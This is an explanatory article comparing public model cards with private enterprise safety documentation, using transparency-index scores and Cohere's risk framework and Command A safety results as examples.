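# Private Safety Documentation for Enterprise AI Customers and Public Model Cards

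## What is the difference between a model card and private customer documentation?

A model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Private customer documentation covers some of the same topics, but the vendor shares it only with customers, prospective customers and auditors, usually after they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to pass on what they read.

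Anyone can read a model card, but a reader who finds a gap in it can do little more than write to the developer, who may not reply. A bank placing a large order can ask the developer's sales team about the same gap and refuse to sign until it gets an answer. The bank then can't share the answer with anyone else because of its nondisclosure agreement.

Private documentation matters most at enterprise vendors, which sell AI models mainly to businesses and governments. These customers were getting private documentation with their software long before language models existed, and they mostly learned to ask whether a supplier would keep their data safe. Model cards were the first documents to cover a newer question, whether the product itself might write something harmful.

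### From model cards to system cards

Model cards date from October 2018, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed that every trained model should come with a short standard record. Many people date the paper to 2019 because Mitchell and colleagues presented it at a conference that January. The proposed record had nine sections: the model, its intended uses, factors, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical questions, and remaining warnings and advice. The "factors" are the groups of people and the conditions across which a model's performance might vary.

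An important part of Mitchell and colleagues' model card proposal is reporting results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average accuracy figure can hide the fact that a classifier works well on young women and badly on old men. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the card as a page or two long. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

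*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) proposed cards that policy makers, developers and users could all read to compare models heading by heading. This works only if most developers fill in the same headings, which the proposal could not require them to do. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output.

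System cards developed from model cards as companies turned models into products. A chatbot combines a model with filters, hidden instructions and sometimes tools, but a model card covers only the model. Meta used the term "system card" in early 2022 for explanations of whole products, such as the ranking of posts on Instagram. OpenAI adopted it that April for its image generator DALL·E 2, and used it in March 2023 for GPT-4. In the GPT-4 card, which was about sixty pages long, OpenAI described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous output from the model before release, and printed answers from before and after its fixes.

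A system card of this kind is closer to a report on one release than to the nine-section template Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It can cover safety in much more depth than they had in mind, but its author largely chooses which tests to describe, and developers are harder to compare.

### Cohere and AI21 Labs

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells language models and related software to companies and governments. In its written submission to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), it called itself the leading enterprise-focused developer of such models and said it had not taken multi-billion-dollar funding from a technology giant. Its main recent model is Command A+, which Cohere (2026) released in May for governments, regulated industries and critical infrastructure. The model has open weights, so anyone may download and run it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According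 to The Decoder's *Cohere open sources its strongest model yet*, it scored just under 37 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, roughly level with Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Cohere's developer documentation also lists other recent releases, including North Mini Code, a coding model, and a July 2026 model that transcribes spoken Arabic. Cohere is privately held, and on 16 September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The merged firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), valued the deal at about $20 billion and reported that Schwarz Group, the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, would invest €500 million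 and that regulators still had to approve the merger.

AI21 Labs, founded in Israel in 2017, competed for the same customers but has since largely left the market for models. Its Jamba models handle very long documents, and customers can run them on their own servers. AI21's *Jamba* documentation page lists Jamba2 Mini and Jamba2 3B, both from January 2026, as the newest versions. In May 2026 the company stopped selling its models as standalone products and cut its staff from about 180 to 70. It moved what remained to Maestro, a system that picks the best combination of models and tools for a customer's AI agents, according to Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua's AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. Israeli newspapers disagree on how final this is. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reports that the company is halting Jamba's development, while Globes' *Shashua's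 AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reports that the remaining staff are still improving its language models. Ownership is also unclear. AI21's investors include Nvidia, Google and Intel. Calcalist's sources said the cloud company Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team, but AI21 denied that anyone had bought the company. Amnon Shashua, one of the three founders, has since told AI21 that he will leave the company and its board, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*.

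Amazon has scheduled the older Jamba 1.5 models for removal from its cloud service on 26 November 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. People who have downloaded Jamba weights can go on running them for years, but AI21's retreat leaves them with only the documentation it published and no sales team to ask for more.

### How a company buys a model

If an insurer wants a language model to summarise claims files, someone on its security team might start at the vendor's trust portal, a website that lists security certificates and lets customers request restricted reports. AI21's Jamba page links to its trust portal and lists an audit report (SOC 2) and three certificates (ISO 27001, ISO 27017 and ISO 27018).

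- An audit report is an independent auditor's written account of whether a company's controls met stated criteria.
- A certificate is a short statement by a certification body that a company's way of managing something meets a standard.

All four items on AI21's list concern data security and privacy. Even ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, does not certify how a model behaves.

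To see the restricted reports, the insurer signs an NDA, often by clicking a button on the portal. These reports typically include the full SOC 2 report and a summary of the latest penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the vendor's systems. The insurer's staff check them for exceptions, the places where the auditor found a control missing or not working.

Outsiders don't normally check a model card like this, and small errors go uncorrected. On its Jamba page, AI21 gives the models' knowledge cutoff as 22 August 2024, but in the limitations section it dates the training dataset to March 2024 and says the models have no information after that.

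The next document is the security questionnaire, a list of questions about controls and risks that the vendor must answer before the sale goes ahead. It is the first document in which the buyer chooses the topics, so an insurer worried about unfair summaries can ask about them. But most of the questions come from security and procurement staff using templates that predate language models.

A court may not enforce a vendor's answers to a questionnaire, so the insurer's lawyers try to put the important commitments in the contract. Typical clauses cover what the vendor may do with the insurer's data and how fast it must report a breach. The whole process can take months. A small firm that signs up online with a credit card skips nearly all of it, accepting the standard terms and relying on the public documents.

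After signing, the insurer repeats part of the vendor review, usually once a year, because an audit report covers a past period and becomes outdated. Yearly reviews suit a data centre better than a model, which may be retired within a year. AI21's page lists five retired Jamba versions, each of which lasted less than a year from its snapshot date. Jamba Large 1.6 dates from March 2025 and was retired by early August, so an insurer that reviewed its vendor every spring could have missed it.

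### Information security and model safety

Two different things can go wrong with the insurer's new tool. One is a failure of information security, such as an attacker getting into the vendor's servers and copying a database of claims files with names and medical details. This can happen even if the model's summaries are flawless.

Model safety concerns what the model does when it runs as designed, so it can fail even when nobody breaks in, the security controls work and the logs are in order. Suppose two claimants report nearly the same accident. The model summarises one account neutrally but describes the other, from a claimant with a foreign name, as evasive. An employee reads the summary and refuses the second claim.

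The insurer would have needed different evidence to foresee each problem. A penetration test or an audit report might have exposed the weak server, but neither would have revealed the slanted summary. For that, the insurer needs a safety evaluation, a test of whether the model produces harmful, biased or dangerous output, preferably with results for each group of claimants, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed. AI21 warns on its Jamba page that the models tend to hold and amplify the biases in their training data, including those about race, religion, gender and class, but gives no figures. The insurer therefore cannot tell from the page whether bias will affect one summary in ten or one in ten thousand.

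Private deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own servers or private cloud, makes security paperwork less useful than usual and test results on behaviour more useful. AI21 advertises it as offering "zero data visibility for the model vendor". If the claims files never leave the insurer's systems, an attacker has to break into the insurer to get them, so the audit of the vendor's hosted service is much less relevant. The model's bias remains because it is in the weights, and the vendor cannot see the summaries, so it will not notice a pattern that the insurer has missed.

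Some failures involve both model safety and information security. If a model writes insecure code, its misbehavior creates a security hole. Hidden text in a claims file can also cause a model to reveal another customer's details. A vendor could reasonably classify such cases as either kind of failure, so a buyer who asks only one team may not hear about them.

### The joint recommendations of 2022

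Cohere, AI21 Labs and OpenAI took a public position on documenting weaknesses in a joint statement on 2 June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT appeared. In OpenAI's announcement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), the companies called their advice preliminary and applicable to any organisation that develops or deploys large language models.

OpenAI's *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* is a short text with three headings. Under the first, on misuse, the companies advised providers to publish usage guidelines that prohibit harms such as spam and fraud, and to enforce them with filters, rate limits and monitoring. Under the third, on working with others, they recommended diverse teams and decent conditions for the workers who review model outputs.

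The second heading, on unintentional harm, is the most relevant to model cards. The companies said providers should evaluate their models comprehensively, reduce bias in the training data and train the models with human feedback. Providers should also "document known weaknesses and vulnerabilities", such as bias and the ability to produce insecure code. In some cases prevention cannot remove every unintended harm, so users need to know what is left. The companies also wanted the documentation to include safety advice for particular models and uses.

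The recommendation to "document" known weaknesses does not specify who should have access to the documentation. Other recommendations explicitly call on vendors to "publish" usage guidelines and "publicly disclose" lessons learned about safety and misuse. The recommendation on evaluations does not mention releasing the results. A vendor that shared its list of weaknesses only with customers under NDA would therefore comply with the recommendation on weaknesses.

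That may be reading too much into a one-page statement. All three companies offered their models to developers over the internet, where "documentation" ordinarily means public web pages, and AI21 lists Jamba's limitations on such a page. The companies also hoped that their principles would be useful whatever the release strategy, including open-sourcing. The private reading doesn't make sense for open weights, because someone can download Command A+ or Jamba2 without signing an NDA or filling in a questionnaire, and would not see a weakness that the vendor had documented only for its customers.

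## Do enterprise AI vendors publish less than other developers?

In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose to the public, enterprise vendors took the top three places and averaged more than twice the score of other developers. People commonly assume that enterprise vendors publish less than companies such as OpenAI or Meta, which also serve consumers, because a vendor that can answer a bank's questions under an NDA has less need to answer them in public. The index is evidence against that assumption, but it included only four enterprise vendors, all of which had volunteered, so the result may not hold for those that didn't take part.

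### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A developer earned one point for each of 100 indicators on which it disclosed enough detail. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and labour. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and the safeguards added in training. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage policies, incident reports and who the customers are.

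In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on its flagship model that answered every indicator. Seven agreed. The researchers wrote the reports for six more companies they considered too important to leave out, working from public documents and using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers then scored each item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

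Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many later argued their case in emails and meetings. This raised the average score by almost 10 points. AI21 gained the most, rising from 47 points to 66. The researchers put all the reports online, so companies could also use them to publish information for the first time. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score therefore depends partly on how much work a company's staff put into the index.

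The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is still the newest on the index's website, but many of the models in it are now old. For example, AI21's entry is for Jamba 1.6, and AI21 had retired the large version before the scores came out.

### The scores

The mean score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers have replaced or rewritten most of the indicators since then. The table gives each company's total and its points on the two groups of indicators closest to model safety. One group covers risks (which ones the developer considered, how it tested for them and who else tested for them). The other covers mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce those risks.

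| Company | Sells to | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 5 | 4 | IBM |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 2 | 2 | Writer |
| AI21 | Businesses | 66 | 3 | 3 | AI21 |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 3 | 4 | Researchers |
| Google | Both | 41 | 1 | 2 | Google |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 2 | 3 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 3 | 4 | OpenAI |
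| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 1 | 1 | Researchers |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 1 | 0 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | 0 | 1 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues give two totals each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher totals, the only ones that reproduce the published mean.

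The four enterprise vendors averaged 68 points, and the other nine developers averaged 29. According to Stanford CRFM, the gap is widest in disclosures about what goes into a model, where enterprise vendors earned about five times as many points as the rest.

The enterprise vendors still lead on the ten safety indicators, averaging 6 points against 2.3, but IBM accounts for much of that lead. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 7, more than AI21, Amazon or Writer. Writer ranks second overall but sixth on these indicators. The yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure depth, since a developer can earn the point for publishing risk tests with either a handful of numbers or a hundred-page system card.

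### Do business customers make vendors publish more?

Wan and colleagues suggest that enterprise vendors disclose more because their customers want the information. A company that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks. It may want to know what data the model was trained on, how it performed in risk tests and which safeguards are available, whereas someone choosing a chatbot for personal use can do little with such details. Vendors seem to think openness attracts customers. IBM Research advertised IBM's 23-point lead over the next company in *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

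This explains why an enterprise vendor would have answers ready, but not why it would publish them. An insurer could get the same answers under an NDA, without the vendor revealing them to its competitors.

The index's earlier editions also suggest that customer demand is an incomplete explanation. In 2023, when the mean score was 37, AI21 scored 25, Amazon scored 12, and Cohere was close to the mean. It was roughly true then that enterprise vendors published less than other developers. All three companies already had business customers, whose questions had not led them to publish much.

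In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to write their own reports. About half the points that AI21, Writer and Aleph Alpha, the German company that Cohere has since agreed to merge with, earned that year came from information that had not been public before. These vendors apparently had the information, or could put it together within a few months, and published it when asked.

The four enterprise vendors also differ a lot from each other. Amazon got the same result as Google on 82 of the 100 indicators but matched IBM on only 44. Amazon and Google both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large AI developers whose five members in the index all scored between 31 and 46. Knowing that Amazon is a technology giant would have predicted its score better than knowing that it sells its models to businesses.

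Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four researchers who worked on the index, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. This explanation fits the scores better than customer demand does, but it doesn't explain why IBM and Amazon chose so differently.

### Who counts as an enterprise vendor

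Wan and colleagues counted a company as enterprise-focused if it offered its flagship model through its own API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model, and had no consumer app on the Google Play store. Anyone can check these criteria, but they are a poor guide to where a company's money comes from. Anthropic and Mistral both sell a lot to other companies, yet they count as hybrids because they have chatbot apps. Moving both into the enterprise group would lower its average from 68 to 56 and shrink the gap from 39 points to 28.

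The researchers' way of gathering information also favoured the enterprise vendors. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. All four enterprise vendors wrote their own, but only three of the other nine companies did (Google, Meta and OpenAI). Among companies that wrote their own, the enterprise vendors averaged 68 points and the other three averaged 36. This suggests that self-reporting explains some of the gap but probably not most of it, though seven companies is a small sample.

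### The companies that declined

A bigger problem is that the index includes only enterprise vendors that agreed to take part. The researchers scored six companies that had not submitted reports, but none was enterprise-focused under their rule. They gave one of the six, xAI, a score of 14, but did not score Cohere, which had declined to take part.

Cohere was one of seven companies that declined to submit reports, along with 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Wan and colleagues count ten companies that did not take part but name only these nine. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

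One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this type of transparency is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Wan and colleagues do not name the third company, but several of those that declined sell heavily to businesses, including Adobe, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. At least one company without a score thinks enterprise vendors should be held to a different standard of public disclosure.

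Even if every missing vendor published nothing and scored zero, it would take at least six of them to erase the enterprise group's lead. The four scored vendors have 272 points between them. Adding five vendors at zero would lower the group's average to 30.2, still slightly above the other companies' 28.6, and adding a sixth would lower it to 27.2. Adding only Adobe, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia at zero would leave the average at 34.

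Assuming a score of zero for the missing vendors is too pessimistic, because every company in the index earned points for basics such as publishing its terms of use. If the missing vendors each scored 14, the lowest total in the table, it would take eleven of them to erase the enterprise group's lead. Microsoft might not belong in that group, since it has a consumer app for its Copilot assistant, and a low score for Microsoft would then count against the other group.

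The lead would therefore probably remain among the prominent developers that the researchers contacted, but it could be far smaller than 39 points. The index also covers only prominent developers, so it is weak evidence about the many smaller companies that sell models to businesses.

### What IBM, Writer and Amazon disclosed

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains IBM's answers, many of which are unusually specific. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and the energy for the final training run at 757 megawatt-hours. It also disclosed that 26% of its model team works under the director of model safety. IBM does not train on its business customers' prompts and did not acquire new human-written data, so it earned points on five other indicators by having nothing to report.

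IBM reported seven risk-test scores, one for each type of harm. The scores come from AttaQ, a set of prompts published by IBM and designed to draw harmful answers out of a model. An 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model scored between 0.81 (for leaking personal information) and 0.87 (for deception), where higher is safer. IBM said it holds back any model that averages below 0.8. It was the only company whose risk tests outsiders could repeat with published prompts and code, which is an advantage over results that readers must take on trust.

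The seven numbers include a single score of 0.85 for discrimination, with no breakdown by group, so an insurer could not tell from them whether the model treats claimants with foreign names differently. They also have no separate category for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

IBM earned some of its points by describing private documentation. It pays two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some Granite models before release, and both send their results directly to IBM. IBM earned points for naming the companies and explaining the terms, without having to publish the results. It also earned a point for outside access to its training data because Schellman, the firm that audited it for ISO/IEC 42001, had seen the data. Knowing that outside firms did these checks is useful, but the public does not learn what they saw.

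Wan and colleagues also list IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI as the three companies that disclose how well their mitigations work. But IBM received the point for explaining why it does not measure risk before applying mitigations. Its report said that the untuned model is not suitable for the tests.

Writer, an American company that sells models and AI agents to large businesses, disclosed almost as much as IBM about resources. It put the cost of its Palmyra X5 model at about $7–8 million, and was the only company besides IBM to disclose the energy and water used in training. It disclosed much less about safety. Writer listed the risks it had considered and the mitigations it had used, but did not earn the points for publishing risk test results or for showing which mitigation addressed which risk. It earned one of its two mitigation points for describing how it protects the model from theft, which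 is an information security measure.

Amazon disclosed little about how it built Nova Premier. It earned no points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, and for 33 of the 100 indicators it said it does not disclose the information publicly. It did better on safeguards. It said which outside parties it hires to evaluate risks, matched its mitigations to particular risks, and earned every point for the protections it offers to companies that build on its models. But like Writer, it earned no point for publishing risk test results when the model came out, so customers of either company who wanted those results would have had to ask for them.

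### Safety information about enterprise agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a less flattering picture of enterprise products. It records what was publicly known at the end of 2025 about 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The index's website still shows this edition, with updates.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its guardrails, its test results and any testing by third parties. They found nothing public in 66% of cases for the 13 enterprise agents, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat agents such as ChatGPT and Claude.

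Security certificates and similar compliance standards were much easier to find than safety results. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They write that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security.

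One example is Breeze, a tool from the marketing software company HubSpot that lets businesses set up their own agents. A business can set these agents to start automatically when data changes and to act without anyone's approval. HubSpot has a trust portal, lists certifications, and says that the company PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, but it has not published the test's method or results. There is a good deal of public information about how HubSpot protects data, but little about how often such agents do something they shouldn't.

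The two indexes disagree partly because they measure different things. Wan and colleagues scored companies that train models, while Staufer and colleagues deliberately recorded only information about the agent itself. Most enterprise agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A Breeze customer can read OpenAI's system card for the underlying model, but the agent also has tools, permissions and access to the customer's records. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with documents about the model and publish little or nothing about the agent built on it.

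The agent researchers also relied on what was already public. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and included the comments they received, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Their method is closer to that of the 2023 transparency index, in which AI21 and Amazon did badly, and may better show what the public could find without a vendor's help. It may also miss tests that vendors share privately with customers.

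IBM appears in both indexes. It has the highest score ever recorded for model transparency, but Staufer and colleagues found no system card for its enterprise agent, watsonx Orchestrate, and no documented way for a user to stop the agent while it runs.

There is a similar difference between OpenAI's own products. OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, which consumers can use, with tests for jailbreaks, made-up answers, unfairness and help with weapons. Staufer and colleagues found optional guardrails but little information about built-in protections for AgentKit, which businesses use to build agents. OpenAI may have a good reason for this, since it can't test an agent that a customer hasn't designed yet. But the customer can't inspect the underlying model, so each needs information from the other, and neither is required to publish it.

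## What has Cohere made public about the safety of its models?

Cohere has published a policy on managing the risks of its models and detailed safety scores for Command A, which it released in 2025. The model card, documentation page and launch announcement for Command A+, the more capable model that followed in May 2026, contain no safety scores. Because Cohere declined to take part in the transparency index, outsiders have to rely on these documents and a few reviews by researchers.

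### The Secure AI Frontier Model Framework

Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025 and seems not to have updated it since. On the announcement page, Cohere still calls it the first published version. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR lists update dates for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only a publication date for Cohere's.

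Cohere divides the framework into five components:

- **Risk identification.** Cohere looks at how people could misuse its models, how the models could cause harm in ordinary use, and how attackers could get into its systems. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business setting.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** This covers security controls, such as strict limits on which employees can reach unreleased model weights, and measures that shape the model's behaviour.
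- **Risk assurance.** Cohere tests its models and hires outside specialists to attack the software containers in which customers receive them. Customers can also run their own tests with Cohere's help.
- **Transparency.** Cohere undertakes to share information with customers, government agencies and the public.
- **Research and external engagement.** Cohere gives outside researchers cheap access to its models and pays people who find security flaws.

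According to Cohere, businesses consider a model "safe for use" when it doesn't produce harmful output and nobody can breach the systems around it. Cohere's framework therefore covers both model safety and information security, but it is more specific about security. Cohere names many of its security controls but sets no limit on how often a model may produce harmful output.

Cohere has three goals for model behaviour: preventing harmful output in the languages its customers use, making models stick to the guardrails a customer has chosen, and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The guardrails are called Safety Modes. A publisher might choose the "contextual" mode so that the model will discuss violent historical events, while a company giving the model to all its staff might choose "strict", which rules out profanity, explicit content and violence.

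In the transparency section, Cohere says it publishes documentation of its models' capabilities, evaluation results and limitations, and points readers to its model cards, usage policy, technical guides and trust portal. It doesn't list the tests it will report for each model or give a deadline for reporting them.

Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether to release a model to the Chief Scientist, who relies on a last round of performance and safety tests. Cohere's modelling organisation runs those tests, so the people who build a model also check it. Cohere does not describe a separate safety officer or board committee with the power to block a release.

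### Are enterprise risks different?

Cohere illustrates its approach with four harms, which it rates for the enterprise settings where it expects customers to use its models.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
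| Child sexual exploitation | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The two "low" ratings reflect the controls that employers usually place on their staff. Cohere argues that risk depends on who can use a model, what product it is part of and what data it can reach. An employee who asks the company's writing assistant for malware is breaking the employer's rules and may be caught, a deterrent that doesn't apply to someone using a consumer chatbot at home. Cohere accepts that the risks would be different if the same models were used in a consumer chatbot.

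The argument has some merit. An insurer buying a model to summarise claims has more reason to worry about discrimination than about bioweapons. The argument also led Cohere to include discrimination among the risks its policy covers, which few other developers do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies, and only Cohere's and Nvidia's cover discrimination.

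Many enterprise products are open to the public. Cohere describes customer support as a common use of its models, and a person using a phone company's support chat hasn't agreed to any staff policy. The phone company can add filters and choose the strict mode, but it can't discipline customers as it would employees.

Open weights are a bigger problem for the argument. Anyone can download Command A+, and one version had 11,950 downloads in a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Cohere Labs, the company's research arm. Someone running the model at home has no employer overseeing their use, and Cohere can't cut off their access. The "low" ratings for malware and child sexual exploitation depend on controls that are missing here.

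*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report, had already distinguished an "enterprise" setting, in which Cohere deploys the model for a customer, from a "default" setting, such as an open-weights release, in which Cohere has no control over how people use the model. The framework has no second set of ratings for the default setting.

### Why Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities

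Unlike nine of the 12 policies that METR compared, Cohere's has no capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It commits not to release a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

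Cohere's reasons for not doing this are mainly methodological. It says that studies of whether models will gain such abilities, and whether real harm would follow, often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen or a developed way of measuring it. Its main example is biological weapons. Getting information is only one step towards a weapon, and Cohere says existing research ignores the other steps and doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

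A model's ability to answer questions about pathogens is weak evidence that it could help someone build a weapon, as Cohere says, but a threshold can take account of this. OpenAI's threshold concerns help beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021, including the internet. Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help novices. According to METR, OpenAI found that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. These findings are uncertain, but they are measurements of existing models.

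A company can also set a threshold without believing that its models will reach it soon, because it is committing to act if tests show a certain ability. It does have to run the tests, which can be expensive because they may need biologists and human volunteers. Cohere doesn't cite this cost as a reason.

### The launch rule

Cohere considers a model ready to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from previously launched versions. It uses this rule, which it calls its "bright line" for acceptable risk, instead of thresholds. It also says it investigates and mitigates any regression before release.

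The rule is simple, applies to every significant new version and doesn't require predictions. It also compares each model with its predecessor, so Cohere can't lower its standards just because a competitor has.

How well the rule works depends on details that Cohere doesn't give, including what counts as significant. Suppose a significant fall is one of more than 2 points from the previous version. The invented scores below are the percentages of risky prompts that four successive versions of a model answer safely.

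| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 90 | 91 | 91 | 84 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 86.5 | 85 | 83.5 |
| Sexual content | 30 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Help with biological weapons | No test | No test | No test | No test |

Cohere would hold back version 4 because it fell 7 points on violence and hate. New training often damages something that used to work, and regression tests are good at detecting this because they compare the new version with the last one.

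Once engineers had repaired that score, version 4 could be released. Its self-harm score would be 4.5 points lower than version 1's, after three drops of 1.5 points that were each too small to count. Cohere could prevent this by comparing each version with the best earlier score, which would have stopped version 3. It may already do so, since Cohere's wording refers to earlier "versions" in the plural.

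The sexual content score passes every time because it was bad from the start. A minimum score, such as the one IBM sets for its models, would solve this problem. Explicit limits also let outsiders see when a company weakens its standards, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

The model's ability to help with biological weapons could grow with each version without breaking the rule, because there is no score to fall.

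A safety score can also stay the same while the model becomes more dangerous. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model solves 25% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of agentic coding, compared with 3% for the earlier Command A Reasoning. If both models refused 95% of requests for malware, Cohere would see no regression, but Command A+'s responses to the other 5% would probably be more useful to a criminal.

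It's also unclear how the rule applies to a new kind of product. Cohere describes North Mini Code, released in 2026, as its first agentic coding model. Cohere could compare it with Command A+ on general safety tests, but had no earlier coding agent of its own to compare it with.

### Safety results for Command A

The Command A technical report gives Cohere's fullest public account of a model's safety. In the main safety test, Cohere gave the model prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers in five areas, without any safety instructions. Another language model judged the answers. The table compares Command A with the older Command R+ Refresh and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-scoring large model in the report.

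| Result (%) | Command R+ Refresh | Command A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, overall | 30.2 | 70.4 | 80.0 |
| Misinformation | 42.3 | 67.9 | 76.9 |
| Self-harm | 21.9 | 61.2 | 90.4 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 45.9 | 87.5 | 98.5 |
| Sexual content | 5.1 | 63.1 | 94.4 |
| Violence and hate | 47.3 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest, a public test) | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
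| Harmless prompts refused (Cohere's own test) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 4.1 |

Command A is much safer than its predecessor in every area, but it still gave unsafe answers to almost four in ten of the self-harm prompts, compared with about one in ten for Claude. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

The older model, Command R+ Refresh, gave safe answers to fewer than half of the prompts about child sexual exploitation. Without a minimum score, a successor judged only against that model would have passed with 46%.

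Cohere says that the overall score is the average of the five areas, but Command A's five scores average 73.9, while its reported overall score is 70.4. The overall scores of all nine large models in the report are between 2 and 11 points lower than their averages, while those of the five small models match. The table's caption doesn't explain the difference. Command A ranks third among the large models by either the overall score or the average, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B.

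Some of the tests also seem to be small. The misinformation scores of the other 13 models are all consistent with a set of 26 prompts, in which a single answer would move the score by almost 4 points. Every score on Cohere's own refusal test is consistent with a set of 170 prompts. If that is the right number, Command A wrongly refused 12 harmless prompts and its predecessor refused 9. Command A therefore scored slightly worse, but a difference of three prompts could easily be due to chance, and the model improved on XSTest. Cohere presumably didn't consider the change significant, since it launched Command A, but it doesn't discuss it in its safety results.

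The report also compares Command A head-to-head with rival models, using several language models to judge which gave the safer answer to the same prompt. Command A beat every large rival. However, when both answers are equally safe, the better-written one wins, so the result partly measures quality. The judges agreed with human annotators 77.7% of the time.

For enterprise customers, the most useful result may be a test of demographic bias. Cohere had models summarise how well CVs suited a job, changed the candidate's race or gender, and checked whether the summaries differed in ways such as how readable they were or how favourably they described the candidate. Command A showed no meaningful differences by gender and failed 1% of the checks for race. Command R7B, a much smaller model, failed about 4% of the checks for race. An insurer worried about how a model describes claimants with foreign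 names would learn more from this test than from a general statement about bias, although results for CVs may not apply to claims files. Cohere also cautions that bias in automated hiring comes mostly from the earlier choice of which CVs to summarise.

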